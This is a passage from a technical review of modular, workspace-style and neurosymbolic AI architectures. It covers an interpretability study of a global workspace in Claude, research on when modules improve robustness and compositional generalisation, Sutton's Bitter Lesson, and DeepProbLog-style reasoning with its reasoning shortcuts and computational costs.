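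Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how activity in the middle of the model affects what it is likely to say, now or later. For each layer, the team computed

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

Here h(t) is the list of numbers for token t at that layer, and h_final(t′) is the list at the last layer for the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the earlier list changes the final one. Averaging it over many positions in 1,000 texts removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying a token's current list by J, then applying the model's usual last step for scoring words, ranks words by how strongly the list tends to make the model say them.

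For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the model's middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains that word. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6, so the model was using the pattern to compute its answer.

Gurnee and colleagues tested for five properties that researchers associate with conscious access:

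- **The model can report the content.** The team split the model's representation of a concept into a part that the lens could read, which carried only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. Swapping the readable part for that of another concept put the new concept among the model's five likeliest answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 5%.
- **Instructions can change it.** When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model copied the sentence, but "orange" was at the top of the lens's list.
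- **It carries steps of reasoning.** On 50 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the hidden step produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.
- **Many operations can use it.** Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing "France" with "China" gave the right new capital, language, continent and currency. Over 16 kinds of question, however, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength.
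- **Routine processing does without it.** After the team replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model worked on a Spanish passage, the model said that the passage was in French. Asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

The patterns also had some of the structure the theory predicts. They carried meaningful content from a little over a third of the way through the model until shortly before the end. About 25 were active at a time, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the model's activity. In the middle layers, the small networks that process each token amplified these patterns roughly ten times as strongly as random ones, which one would expect of a broadcast format.

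Dehaene and Naccache call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They accept that content in the workspace is available to many parts of the model, that routine information mostly stays out of the workspace, and that the arrangement emerged because it was useful for flexible reasoning. Dehaene helped develop the theory, so his support is not surprising, but he and Naccache also list several differences between the model and the brain.

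Dehaene and Naccache were not convinced that entry into the workspace is all-or-nothing, as ignition requires. After seeing their first draft, the Anthropic team blended the representations of two country names in varying proportions. Early layers tracked the blend, while later ones switched sharply to one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache acknowledge this result but still say that ignition "remains to be fully demonstrated".

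Dehaene and Naccache also thought that 25 concepts was a lot for a bottleneck, since human working memory holds three or four items. However, many of the 25 seem to be aspects of one idea. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six were present at any point, and one or two in any single layer. The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, whereas the model's patterns share their units with everything else. Information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction, without the loops that sustain activity in the brain, though Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers and words may partly make up for this. They add that the model lacks a body and a lasting memory of events, but these points concern consciousness more than architecture.

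The newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory* quotes the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that Gurnee and colleagues dropped most of the requirements for a global workspace, except those that naturally accompany the ability to report. He has a point about the architecture, because Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found separate, encapsulated modules outside the workspace. They therefore have evidence of a shared channel, but not of the specialized modules that are supposed to compete for it.

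The evidence for the channel is stronger. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports that an outside team reproduced the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The team's poetry and arithmetic tests failed, possibly because the model was weaker or the team made mistakes. On questions with a hidden step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the step, so these tests did not confirm that the model was using the step. The reviewer was still persuaded that language models have a working memory for intermediate results, but took no strong position on whether it is a global workspace.

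### Whether a bottleneck makes a system robust

A workspace helps when some inputs are bad and the system can keep them out. Bertin-Johannet, Scipio and colleagues (2026), in *An Attention Mechanism for Robust Multimodal Integration in a Global Workspace Architecture*, tested this with simple shapes that the system received as an image, a text description and a list of attributes. The workspace combined the three inputs, g₁ to g₃, as

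z = tanh(α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + α₃g₃)

The weights α add up to 1, and tanh keeps every number in z between −1 and 1. The team trained the workspace and the classifiers that read it on clean data, and froze them. They then added noise to two of the three inputs and trained only a small selector, which set the weights by comparing each input with a blend of all three.

The selector had 4,544 weights, compared with 92,578 and 113,340 in two systems trained end to end on noisy data. It did better than they did at most noise levels not used in training. Its accuracy also fell by less than 5% when the only clean input was one that had always been noisy in training. The selector therefore seems to have learned to recognise unreliable inputs in general. However, one input was always clean, and the noise was added before the workspace, so the selector could still exclude it.

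In *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, Phua (2025) trained agents in a small grid world to remember two cues and report them later. The cues could reach an agent's decisions only through a workspace with four slots. Agents reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes with all four slots and in 28.1% with two. With no slots they always failed, because the cues could not reach their decisions.

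Phua then added random noise to the slots after the agent had written to them. Noise at 4% of the signal's size lowered report accuracy from 100% to 75%, and noise at 10% lowered it to near chance. Training the agents with noise in their slots did not help. According to Phua, accuracy fell because broadcasting spreads noise along with the signal, and because the part of the agent that chose actions read the slots directly, with no filtering step in between.

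A second group of agents casts doubt on this explanation. These agents also had a self-model, a module that observed the workspace and estimated whether the agent's next report would be correct. They stayed above 80% accuracy even when the noise was half the size of the signal, and they remained robust when Phua switched the self-model off and let them choose actions directly from the slots. The experiments therefore show that a workspace can be extremely sensitive to noise, but that reading directly from a noisy workspace is not enough to make an agent fragile. Something in the second group's training probably protected them, but the experiments do not identify it.

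Losing the workspace altogether is a more general problem, because modules can come to rely on it more than they need to. With the workspace off, He and Wu's main models answered only 21–27% of the two-step questions, although the receiving module's own records would have been enough to answer 46–53%. Another version still lost 75 points with the workspace off, even though its receiving module could read both sets of records and could have answered alone.

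A second route between modules can prevent most of this loss. He and Wu added another connection between the two modules that held records, and switched the workspace off for half of the training examples. When the workspace was turned off after training, the two resulting models gave only 22 and 6 fewer correct answers out of 512.

A spare route offers less protection against a wrong message. In the same two models, replacing one message in the workspace still produced 76 and 134 hybrid answers. In the main models, which had no second route, replacing a single message changed nearly every answer. The receiving module could not check whether the name it received was right. A broadcast can also spread one error to several modules. In a version with three receiving modules, replacing one message made all three give their own hybrid answers in 84% of cases.

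The channel in Claude is a single point of failure for only some abilities. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest readable patterns at each token across most of the middle layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero. The model still answered multiple-choice questions and found facts in a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. Written steps give intermediate results another way to reach later computations, much like the second connection in He and Wu's models.

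## Whether modular structure improves generalisation

Designers often hope that modules will help a system cope with changed data, especially new combinations of familiar elements. Mathematical results support this when the modules match the parts of the task, but ordinary training rarely produces such a match. Large monolithic networks can often handle new combinations without one if their training tasks are varied enough.

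### Ten billion combinations from a hundred values

Suppose a robot's surroundings vary by ten independent factors, such as the colour of an object or the slope of the floor, and each factor has ten possible values. There are ten billion (10¹⁰) combinations, but only 10 × 10 = 100 factor values. A network that treats every combination as a separate case can be trained on only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a system with one module per factor only has to learn what each of the 100 values does.

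The saving depends on how the factors combine. If each value simply adds a fixed amount to the answer, 91 well-chosen examples determine the whole function. These are one starting combination and the 90 combinations made by changing one of its ten factors to one of nine other values. If every pair of factors can also interact, the minimum rises to 3,736 examples. If each combination's answer can be unrelated to all the other answers, the system needs all ten billion examples.

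The argument therefore assumes that the factors combine by a simple rule, which the system knows or can learn. Each module also has to receive its own factor and little else, which is difficult when the input is a photograph, because nothing in it marks the factors as separate. The training data has to include every value of every factor, because a module cannot learn the effect of a colour that never appears there.

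Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, applied this argument to neural networks. They found that the amount of training data a monolithic network needs grows exponentially with the number of dimensions along which its input can vary. If ten evenly spaced points cover a line, for example, covering ten dimensions equally finely takes ten billion points. For a modular network whose structure matches the task, the amount of data needed does not depend on the number of dimensions, because each module deals with only a few of them.

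The team tested the idea on functions made from sine waves and on a task called Compositional CIFAR-10, in which a network has to classify several small photographs at once. With ten kinds of object, six photographs allow a million combinations of answers. Modules alone did not produce the gain that the theory predicted, because the network also had to learn which part of the input each module needed. The team therefore developed a learning rule to align the modules with the task. The rule improved generalisation, including to changed data, but a gap between theory and practice remained.

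Modules may also help by keeping tasks from interfering with one another. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) gives a condition under which experts with a learned gate always outperform a single model trained on all the tasks. The worst expert's error must be smaller than the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the tasks, which measures how much their data differ. The divergence is 0 if all tasks have the same data, and about 0.69 for two equally frequent tasks that share no data. Modules are therefore certain to help if the tasks are very different and each expert is good at its own. When the condition fails, either design may perform better.

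### Twenty thousand small networks

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, examined how close ordinary training comes to a perfect match. They generated data from known rules, so they could check which module should handle which case. In the simplest version, each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and a label c for the rule that applies. The correct answer is

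y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

where each rule has its own α and β. For example, rule 1 might be 2x₁ + x₂ and rule 2 might be x₁ − 3x₂. For the numbers 1 and 2, the answer is then 4 under rule 1 and −5 under rule 2. Other versions used more complicated rules suited to attention and to recurrent networks.

All four designs in the comparison received the numbers and the label. The three modular ones had as many modules as there were rules, and they differed in what determined each module's share of the answer:

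| Design | What determines the modules' shares |
|---|---|
| Monolithic | Nothing, since there is only one network |
| Modular | The numbers and the label, through learned weights |
| Modular with rule-based routing | The label alone, through learned weights |
| Perfectly specialised | The researchers, who assign one module to each rule |

The team trained about 20,000 networks of various sizes on 2 to 32 rules. They tested the networks on data like the training data and on data in which the numbers varied more widely or the sequences were longer.

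To see what the modules had learned, they measured collapse, meaning that some modules go unused, separately from specialisation. With R equally common rules and R modules, two of their measures are

collapse = 1 − R × (average share of the least used module)

lack of specialisation = 1 − I / log R

Here I is the mutual information between modules and rules, which measures how much you learn about the rule from knowing which module was chosen. Collapse and lack of specialisation both range from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Suppose there are four rules, modules 1 and 2 handle one rule each, module 4 handles the other two, and module 3 does nothing. Module 3's share is 0, so collapse is 1 − 4 × 0 = 1. The mutual information is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2, so lack of specialisation is only 0.25. If all four modules instead contribute equally to every rule, collapse is 0 but lack of specialisation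 is 1, so an even load is not evidence that modules have specialised.

The perfectly specialised networks usually did best on both familiar and changed data, and they learned faster. Their advantage was substantial with many rules but small with few. Ordinary modular networks beat monolithic ones by only a small margin overall, and the monolithic networks were sometimes better when there were few rules.

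Training rarely found the ideal assignment of modules to rules. Collapse and lack of specialisation both grew worse as the number of rules increased, even though good specialisation would have helped most when there were many rules. Routing by the label alone improved performance but only slightly improved specialisation, even though the label was all the router needed.

Mittal and colleagues used new data at every training step, so their experiments do not measure how much modules reduce the number of training examples needed. The advantage of perfect specialisation in these experiments must have come from something else, such as less interference between rules. Mittal and colleagues also did not tune the training settings for each design, and they suggest that load balancing or other additions might bring ordinary modular networks closer to the ideal.

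### When modules specialise

*On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) explains mathematically why specialisation is so hard to learn. It studies linear networks, which only multiply and add. One small example has eight objects, one for each combination of two sizes, two shapes and two colours. The network receives these three features and a unique identifier for each object. Some outputs depend only on the features, while others are unique to each object.

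Learning the unique outputs requires training on all eight objects. A module that learned only the feature-based outputs could learn them from three objects, as long as no two were exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. Three objects picked at random meet this condition with probability 57%, and four include a suitable three with probability 91%.

In a dense network, where every unit connects to all units in the next layer, gradient descent always makes the feature-based outputs depend partly on the identifiers. Separating the network by output alone does not remove this dependence. Jarvis and colleagues found that removing it requires one module that receives only the features and produces only the outputs that depend on them, and another module that handles everything else. If even some of the identifiers reach the first module, it no longer learns a rule based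 only on the features.

A network that relies partly on object identifiers can still classify unseen objects correctly. Suppose a dense linear network learns from four objects, chosen so that no two features are correlated, to output +1 for large objects and −1 for small ones. If the weights start near zero, then after gradient descent, size contributes 80% of the output and the identifiers contribute 20%. An unseen object's identifier was absent from training and contributes nothing, so the output is +0.8 or −0.8. A fully separated network would output exactly +1 or −1, but the dense network's output still has the correct sign for every unseen object.

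The interference was more serious in a test with images of three handwritten digits side by side. The network had to identify each digit and also assign the number they formed, from 0 to 999, to one of 1,000 unrelated categories. In a single network, learning the 1,000 categories made the digit labels less accurate on new images. When the team gave each task its own half-sized set of layers, the error on the digit labels fell almost to zero. This result strongly supports separating conflicting tasks, but the researchers knew in advance which tasks conflicted.

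Under some conditions, training can find the division into modules by itself. In *Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally*, Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023) generated tasks from a modular network. They then trained a hypernetwork (a network that produces the weights of another network) on examples of these tasks, without revealing the modules. They proved that the hypernetwork can recover the original modules, up to a linear transformation, without learning exponentially many combinations. One condition is that the training tasks must connect all the modules. If modules 1 to 3 occur only with each other, and so do modules 4 to 6, the data do not determine how the two groups fit together.

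Strict separation between modules may not be desirable for ordinary image classification. *Effects of relational graph modularity and depth on the learning performance* (2025) compared wiring patterns in small networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Mild structural modularity worked best, provided that strong connections between the modules remained. Béna and Goodman's modules specialised clearly only when they had almost no such connections, so the best wiring for accuracy may be quite different from the wiring that produces specialised modules.

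### The Bitter Lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built in what they knew about the problem. This helped for a while, but general methods that could use more computation, chiefly search and learning, eventually did far better. Sutton argues that adding human knowledge looks like the best way to improve a system because the amount of computation hardly changes within a single research project. Over a slightly longer period, computation becomes much cheaper and general methods overtake. He concludes that because the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", researchers should build in only the methods for discovering them.

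A serious objection to hand-designed modules is that any division into modules is a guess about the task. A correct guess saves data at first, but a large enough monolithic network may later learn the same division, along with any overlaps that the designer missed. If the guess is wrong, the system may perform worse at every scale.

Sutton does not regard language models as proof that he was right in *The Bitter Lesson*. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel summarises Sutton's view that these models cannot learn on the job, and that continual learning will need a new architecture however large they become. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports his view that AI needs data from experience instead of static human-produced data. Defending ever larger language models by appealing to *The Bitter Lesson* therefore goes beyond what Sutton now believes.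 But his later statements do not favour hand-designed modules either, since he wants a system that keeps learning from its own experience.

### Generalisation through scale

Experiments on monolithic networks support part of Sutton's argument. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) created tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set. Each module was a table of weights, and the weighted sum of the chosen tables defined a small network. They trained a multilayer perceptron, a plain stack of fully connected layers, to reproduce this network's outputs from an input and a description of the task. They then tested it on combinations of modules left out of training.

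Performance on new combinations improved with more training tasks and, given enough data, with larger networks. In tests with 16 modules combined up to three at a time, the largest networks explained 95–100% of the variation in the correct outputs. It mattered little whether the task was described by a list of modules, an instruction in words, a scrambled code or a few examples, although some forms required a larger network. The number of training tasks needed grew more slowly than the total number of possible tasks.

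Redhardt and colleagues proved that a multilayer perceptron can approximate all the tasks to within an error ε using on the order of 1/√ε + M units, where M is the number of modules. Going from 16 modules to 32 raises the number of ways to choose six of them from 8,008 to 906,192. Memorising each combination separately would then take about 113 times as many units, while the solution in the proof takes at most about twice as many. The experiments suggest that gradient descent often finds this solution, though the proof does not guarantee that it will.

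When the monolithic networks generalised well, a linear decoder could identify from their hidden activity which modules the task required. The same measure of decodability correlated with how well four image generators produced unusual combinations, such as a panda in a Hawaiian shirt with melons for eyes. Earlier, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, had found that the functional modules in typical networks tended not to encourage compositional solutions. The later decoding result suggests that a network can represent the parts of a task usefully without a separate module for each.

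Scaling worked only when the training tasks covered the modules well. The networks generalised poorly if a module was missing from training or if the modules fell into unconnected groups. They also did worse if some modules were rare, though making a few modules especially common did no harm. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied images in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* and concluded that this kind of generalisation depends on the diversity of the data rather than the mere amount.

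*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) gives an example of the value of variety. Its robots learned to follow commands made up of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always training on a third of the possible commands. They succeeded at 85.1% of untrained commands when the vocabulary had six verbs, six adjectives and five nouns, but at 29% when it had four verbs, four adjectives and three nouns. The larger vocabulary also gave them about 60 training commands instead of 16, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of the number of training commands.

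### Where scaling fell short

Those scaling experiments added the modules' weights together, so a network could handle all the modules in parallel. Many practical tasks, such as running a program, are chains in which each step needs the result of the previous one. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trained small transformers on chains of two to six functions and tested them on new chains. Some models learned to give only the final output, while others also learned to give the result of every step.

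When each function replaced letters according to its own random table, the models that gave only the final output scored 0% on new chains of every length, while the step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Both kinds were monolithic, so the difference came from the training data, which showed the step-by-step models where one function ended and the next began.

The models that gave only final outputs often seemed to do much better with functions such as sorting letters, keeping only the vowels or finding the most frequent letter. Pruthi and colleagues traced most of this success to chains that look different but do the same thing. For example, if the most frequent letter of a word is a vowel, it makes no difference whether a chain removes the consonants before or after finding that letter. Accuracy was 70% when every test chain had at least a weak equivalent in training, but 4% when none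 did.

Models that wrote down the steps still became less accurate as the positions of the functions in the test chains differed more from those in training, for instance when a function that had rarely come first in training often did so in the test.

Most of these models had only three layers, but versions with 12 layers showed similar trends. The team also found that equivalent tasks inflated the scores of two larger pretrained models, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3 8B. Llama was tested on predicting the output of real programs, and further training on some programs barely helped it with programs that did something new. These results show that a good score on "unseen" combinations can be misleading, though they do not establish what the largest current models can do. Pruthi and colleagues recommend counting a combination as new only if it computes something that no training combination does.

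### Built-in structure that scales

Sutton's history is stronger evidence against hand-coded knowledge of a subject, such as a chess program's rules for judging a position, than against structure that leaves the content to training. Sutton himself noted that modern vision networks use convolution, which applies the same small detector everywhere in an image. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that people had designed convolution to handle objects that appear in different places.

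Attention also builds in structure by applying the same learned procedure to every token. *Attention as a Hypernetwork* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2025) showed that multi-head attention is mathematically equivalent to a hypernetwork, with a compact internal code that the network can recombine. In their scaling experiments, Redhardt and colleagues found that transformers made better use of additional tasks than multilayer perceptrons did, and acknowledged that "architectural priors do matter when it comes to data efficiency".

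Mixtures of experts have also scaled to some of the largest models. This is weaker evidence that modules improve generalisation, because most of the gain that Shazeer and colleagues found came from the extra weights, not from dividing the network into experts. Attention and expert layers show that structure can still work at larger scales when training determines what each part does. Designs that fix each part's job in advance, such as the Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, have a poorer record so far.

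### When to build the structure in

The case for imposing modules is strongest when data are scarce and the designer already knows the factors. A factory robot, for example, may have separate sensors for the weight of an object and the angle of each joint. If the effects of weight and angle combine in a simple way, separate modules can learn them from far fewer trials than a network that has to discover the division. A vision system trained on millions of varied photographs benefits less from imposed modules, and its designer is less likely to know the right factors.

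Modules also suit tasks with many distinct rules, provided that something reliably identifies which rule applies. A tax program can choose a module by the country named on the form. If the system has to infer the rule from the rest of the input, the results of Mittal and colleagues suggest that training will often divide the work among the modules badly, increasingly so as rules are added. Separate modules may also help with rare rules, because a developer can train one module further without retraining the others.

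A designer who is unsure of the division into modules can test it by leaving some combinations of parts out of training, then comparing how a modular network and a monolithic one of the same size perform on those combinations. The test is informative only if every part appears often enough in training and the omitted combinations require something new. Even then, if the monolithic network does better, the division may still be right, because the modules may have failed to specialise. Repeating the test with modules assigned by hand can help distinguish a wrong division from a failure to specialise.

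## Neural perception joined to symbolic reasoning

A designer who knows the rules of a task can write them as a program and leave only perception to a neural network. The resulting neurosymbolic system can apply its rules to cases that never appeared in training. However, the network may attach the wrong meanings to the symbols the rules use, and exact reasoning about uncertain symbols can take too much computation.

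### The case for explicit rules

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the best-known advocate of such hybrids. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) illustrates the problem using a network that learns to copy binary numbers. Its training examples are all even numbers, which end in 0, such as 0010, 1000 and 1010. The network then copies new even numbers correctly, but given 1111, it typically returns 1110. A person would see the rule f(x) = x after a few examples and apply it to every position.

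Such networks fail because the correct last digit is 0 in every training example, so they learn to output 0 there whatever the input. The last input digit is also always 0, and gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the signal that passes through it, so the weights leading from that digit never change. Marcus found that adding layers or units made no difference. Using the same weights for every position would solve the problem, but only by building in the designer's assumption that all positions follow the same rule.

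Ordinary computer programs avoid the problem by using variables. In y = x + 2, x can stand for any number, and the addition works even for numbers no one has tried before. Marcus argues that much everyday knowledge has this general form. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or colour. He thinks symbol manipulation is the only known way to handle such knowledge reliably. But it does not explain how a system learns, so he wants to combine it with neural networks. He considers this the first of four steps towards robust AI. The others are a large store of knowledge, better reasoning, and internal models of the things in the world and how they change.

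Marcus's argument mostly concerns robustness to changed data, and some of his evidence is old. His examples of unreliable language models come from GPT-2, which could not keep track of clothes left at a dry cleaner's. Redhardt and colleagues have since shown that monolithic networks can handle new combinations of familiar parts. The copying task is harder, because a 1 in the last position never appears in training.

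Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, add that explicit rules let experts put their knowledge into a system directly, which helps when data are scarce. People can also inspect the rules and follow how the system used them to get from the symbols to the answer, but they cannot see how the network arrived at the symbols.

### Six kinds of hybrid

The computer scientist Henry Kautz divided neurosymbolic systems into six types, which Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration*, summarise:

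| Type | How the parts combine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A neural network takes in symbols and puts out symbols | Language models |
| 2 | A symbolic program calls a neural network as a subroutine | The Go program AlphaGo, whose search uses networks to evaluate positions |
| 3 | A network turns raw data into symbols, and a program reasons about them | Systems that answer questions about pictures |
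| 4 | A symbolic program generates or labels the network's training data | Networks trained on the output of algebra software |
| 5 | Rules shape the network's weights or the error it minimises | Logic Tensor Networks |
| 6 | A network contains a complete symbolic reasoner | None, according to Kautz |

Other researchers have since proposed classifications based on different criteria, and the field has not agreed on one. Type 1 covers every ordinary language model, so readers can infer little about a system's design from the label "neurosymbolic".

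### Adding two handwritten digits

DeepProbLog is a programming language that shows in detail how a network and a set of rules can learn together. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, built it by extending ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. In DeepProbLog, a neural network can supply those probabilities. One program adds two handwritten digits with a single rule:

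addition(X, Y, Z) :- digit(X, X2), digit(Y, Y2), Z is X2 + Y2

Images X and Y add up to Z if X shows the digit X2, Y shows the digit Y2, and Z equals X2 + Y2. The network only identifies the digit in each image. It learns from pairs of images labeled with the sum of their digits but not with the digits themselves.

Suppose the images show a 3 and a 5, so the label is 8, and the partly trained network gives these probabilities:

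| Digit | First image | Second image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.3 | 0 |

The logic program adds up the probabilities of all the pairs that make 8. Only 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 contribute here:

P(sum is 8) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.44

The network is trained to increase this total. A small increase in the first image's probability of being a 3 raises the total by 0.7 times that increase, because the second image has a 0.7 probability of being a 5. The same increase for 5 raises the total by only 0.2 times the increase. An increase for 8 has no effect, because the second image would have to be a 0, which has probability 0.

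These rates of change are the gradient that passes back into the network. The network's probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of one digit lowers the total for the others. The pair 3 + 5 accounts for 0.42 of the 0.44 probability that the sum is 8. Given that sum, the first image is therefore a 3 with probability 0.955, a 5 with probability 0.045 and an 8 with probability 0. Gradient descent moves the network's probabilities towards these values, so 3 becomes more likely and 5 and 8 less likely, although nobody labelled the image as a 3.

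Manhaeve and colleagues compared this program with a network that classified the two images together into one of the 19 possible sums. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), an extended version of the work, DeepProbLog learned faster and was more accurate. Its network has to recognise only ten digits, while the other network has to handle 100 combinations of them. DeepProbLog can also add longer numbers without further training. This compositional generalisation depends on the rules of addition, which the programmers supplied.

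The ten probabilities for each image also act as a filter, because a smudge in the background can affect the sum only by changing how the network classifies a digit. If the smudge causes a misclassification, the rule will correctly add the wrong digits.

### Turning a question into a program

DeepProbLog applies the same rule to every pair of digits, but different questions about pictures need different steps. A system can turn the question "How many red cubes are left of the sphere?" into a short program that finds the sphere, selects the objects to its left, keeps the red ones, keeps the cubes among those, and counts them.

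Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in the mid-2010s, use a small trained network for each kind of step and connect these networks differently for each question about a picture. The modules mostly pass each other maps of which parts of the picture matter. The Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which Jiayuan Mao and colleagues introduced in 2019, first picks out the objects in the picture. It then runs a program on the list of objects, using learned scores for how well each one fits a concept such as "red" or "cube".

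Marcus reported in 2020 that the Concept Learner outperformed the deep-learning systems its developers compared it with. *NS-VLA* (2026) lists both designs as early examples of neurosymbolic learning and applies a similar idea to robots, using a plan derived from the instruction to control the robot one step at a time. Language models can now write the program themselves, as in ViperGPT (2023), which answers questions about pictures by writing Python code that calls vision modules.

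The step that turns the question into a program has much the same weakness as a router. If it leaves out "left of the sphere", the system will include cubes that are not left of the sphere in its count, even if every later step works correctly.

### Right answers from wrong symbols

A system can satisfy all its rules even though its symbols mean the wrong things, a problem called a reasoning shortcut. One example in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026) is a driving system that must stop for red lights and for pedestrians. Its network may learn to represent pedestrians as red lights, since the car should stop either way. The mistake becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an emergency vehicle, which may cross red lights but must still stop for pedestrians.

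Another example is a variant of the digit task in which the system receives three images, and the only requirement is that the first two digits add up to the third. A network that reads every image as 0 always meets this requirement, because 0 + 0 = 0. The original task prevents this by supplying the sums as numbers. If the given sum is 8, for example, the two digits cannot both be 0.

However, training on known sums does not always teach a network to read digits correctly. Suppose every training pair consists of an even digit and an odd one. A network could read every even digit as one higher and every odd digit as one lower, so that 4 + 3 becomes 5 + 2. It would get every sum right while misreading every digit. Testing it on more pairs of the same kind would not reveal the error, but if the data later included pairs of even digits, it would read 2 + 4 as 3 + 5 and get the sum wrong.

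In this case, only the correct reading and the shifted one fit all the sums, provided the network reads all images of a digit alike. One labelled digit, or one training pair with two even digits, would be enough to rule out the shift. Real tasks can have many more possible misreadings, and Marra and colleagues discuss several general remedies:

- **Labelling the symbols.** Developers can train the network directly on labelled concepts, such as "pedestrian". This is the most direct solution, but it gives up much of the advantage of training on final answers alone.
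- **Using a pretrained model.** A language or vision model can supply the concepts without manual labels, but the system may inherit its mistakes.
- **Adding rules.** Further constraints rule out some misreadings, but more than one reading may still satisfy them all.
- **Letting users correct the symbols.** This works only if people can understand the concepts and tell when they are wrong.

Rewarding behaviour that people prefer is a less promising remedy. The car that mistakes pedestrians for red lights already behaves correctly in training, so people have nothing to correct in its behaviour.

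A system that could represent several readings of the data could at least warn its users of the ambiguity, but many designs prevent this by treating the symbols as independent. In the example with even and odd digits, a well-calibrated system would divide its confidence between 4 + 3 and 5 + 2. But if it treats the images as independent and gives equal probability to 4 and 5 for the first and to 3 and 2 for the second, half of the probability goes to 4 + 2 and 5 + 3, which have the wrong sum. Training therefore pushes the network toward one reading, and it can become fully confident in the wrong one. Marra and colleagues point out that independence is a choice, and that some neurosymbolic systems represent how symbols depend on one another.

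### The cost of exact reasoning

Weighted model counting means adding up the probabilities of all the combinations of facts that satisfy a formula, such as the digit pairs that make 8. The number of possible combinations grows from 100 for two digits to 100 million for two four-digit numbers. Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

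Many problems have structure that makes them easier. For example, a program can add long numbers one column at a time, as people do on paper. Each column then has at most 200 combinations of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1.

DeepProbLog compiles its logical formula into a circuit of additions and multiplications. In one standard example, Mary calls if there is an alarm and she hears it. She hears an alarm with probability 0.5, and either a burglary (probability 0.1) or an earthquake (probability 0.2) sets one off. Instead of checking all eight combinations of these three facts, the circuit computes 0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but for some formulas the circuit grows exponentially, a problem that faster hardware does not remove.

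One alternative is to stop early and report bounds. In the digit example, suppose the program has checked only the three most likely pairs: 3 + 5 (0.42), 8 + 5 (0.21) and 3 + 3 (0.12). Only 3 + 5 makes 8, and the unchecked pairs have a total probability of 0.25, so the probability that the sum is 8 lies between 0.42 and 0.67. The program can narrow this range by checking more pairs.

Other methods sample some of the combinations or train a second network to imitate the exact calculation. Another method replaces one calculation over all the variables with many small ones, each of which predicts a few variables from the rest. Marra and colleagues report that this method has been used to train on proteins with several thousand interacting amino acids. They conclude that neurosymbolic systems can scale in suitable cases, though approximations may reduce accuracy or weaken guarantees. Since a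 rough signal is often enough for training, a developer can train with a fast approximation and reserve the exact calculation for cases where the system must guarantee its answer.

### Learning around a program without gradients

Symbolic programs usually provide no useful gradient for training, because a rule either holds or does not. Hard routing is difficult to train for a similar reason. DeepProbLog avoids this problem by using the rules only to determine which pairs of digits are correct. The total probability of those pairs changes smoothly with the network's output, so gradient descent can train the network. Any program that can check whether a pair is correct could replace the rules, even if it has no gradient.

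EM-NeSy (2026), one of the methods that Marra and colleagues describe, makes this separation explicit. A reasoning program computes the probability of each symbol given the correct final answer, and the network then trains on these probabilities as if they were labels. For the image of a 3, the label would be 95.5% for 3 and 4.5% for 5. If the reasoning is exact, this produces the same gradient as DeepProbLog.

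Abductive learning instead changes the network's symbols until they satisfy the rules, then uses the revised symbols as labels. If the network reads a 3 and a 6 but the correct sum is 8, the program could change either the 6 to a 5 or the 3 to a 2, so this method can also teach the network the wrong meanings. Other methods run the symbolic program several times on slightly different inputs and estimate a gradient from how the solutions change.

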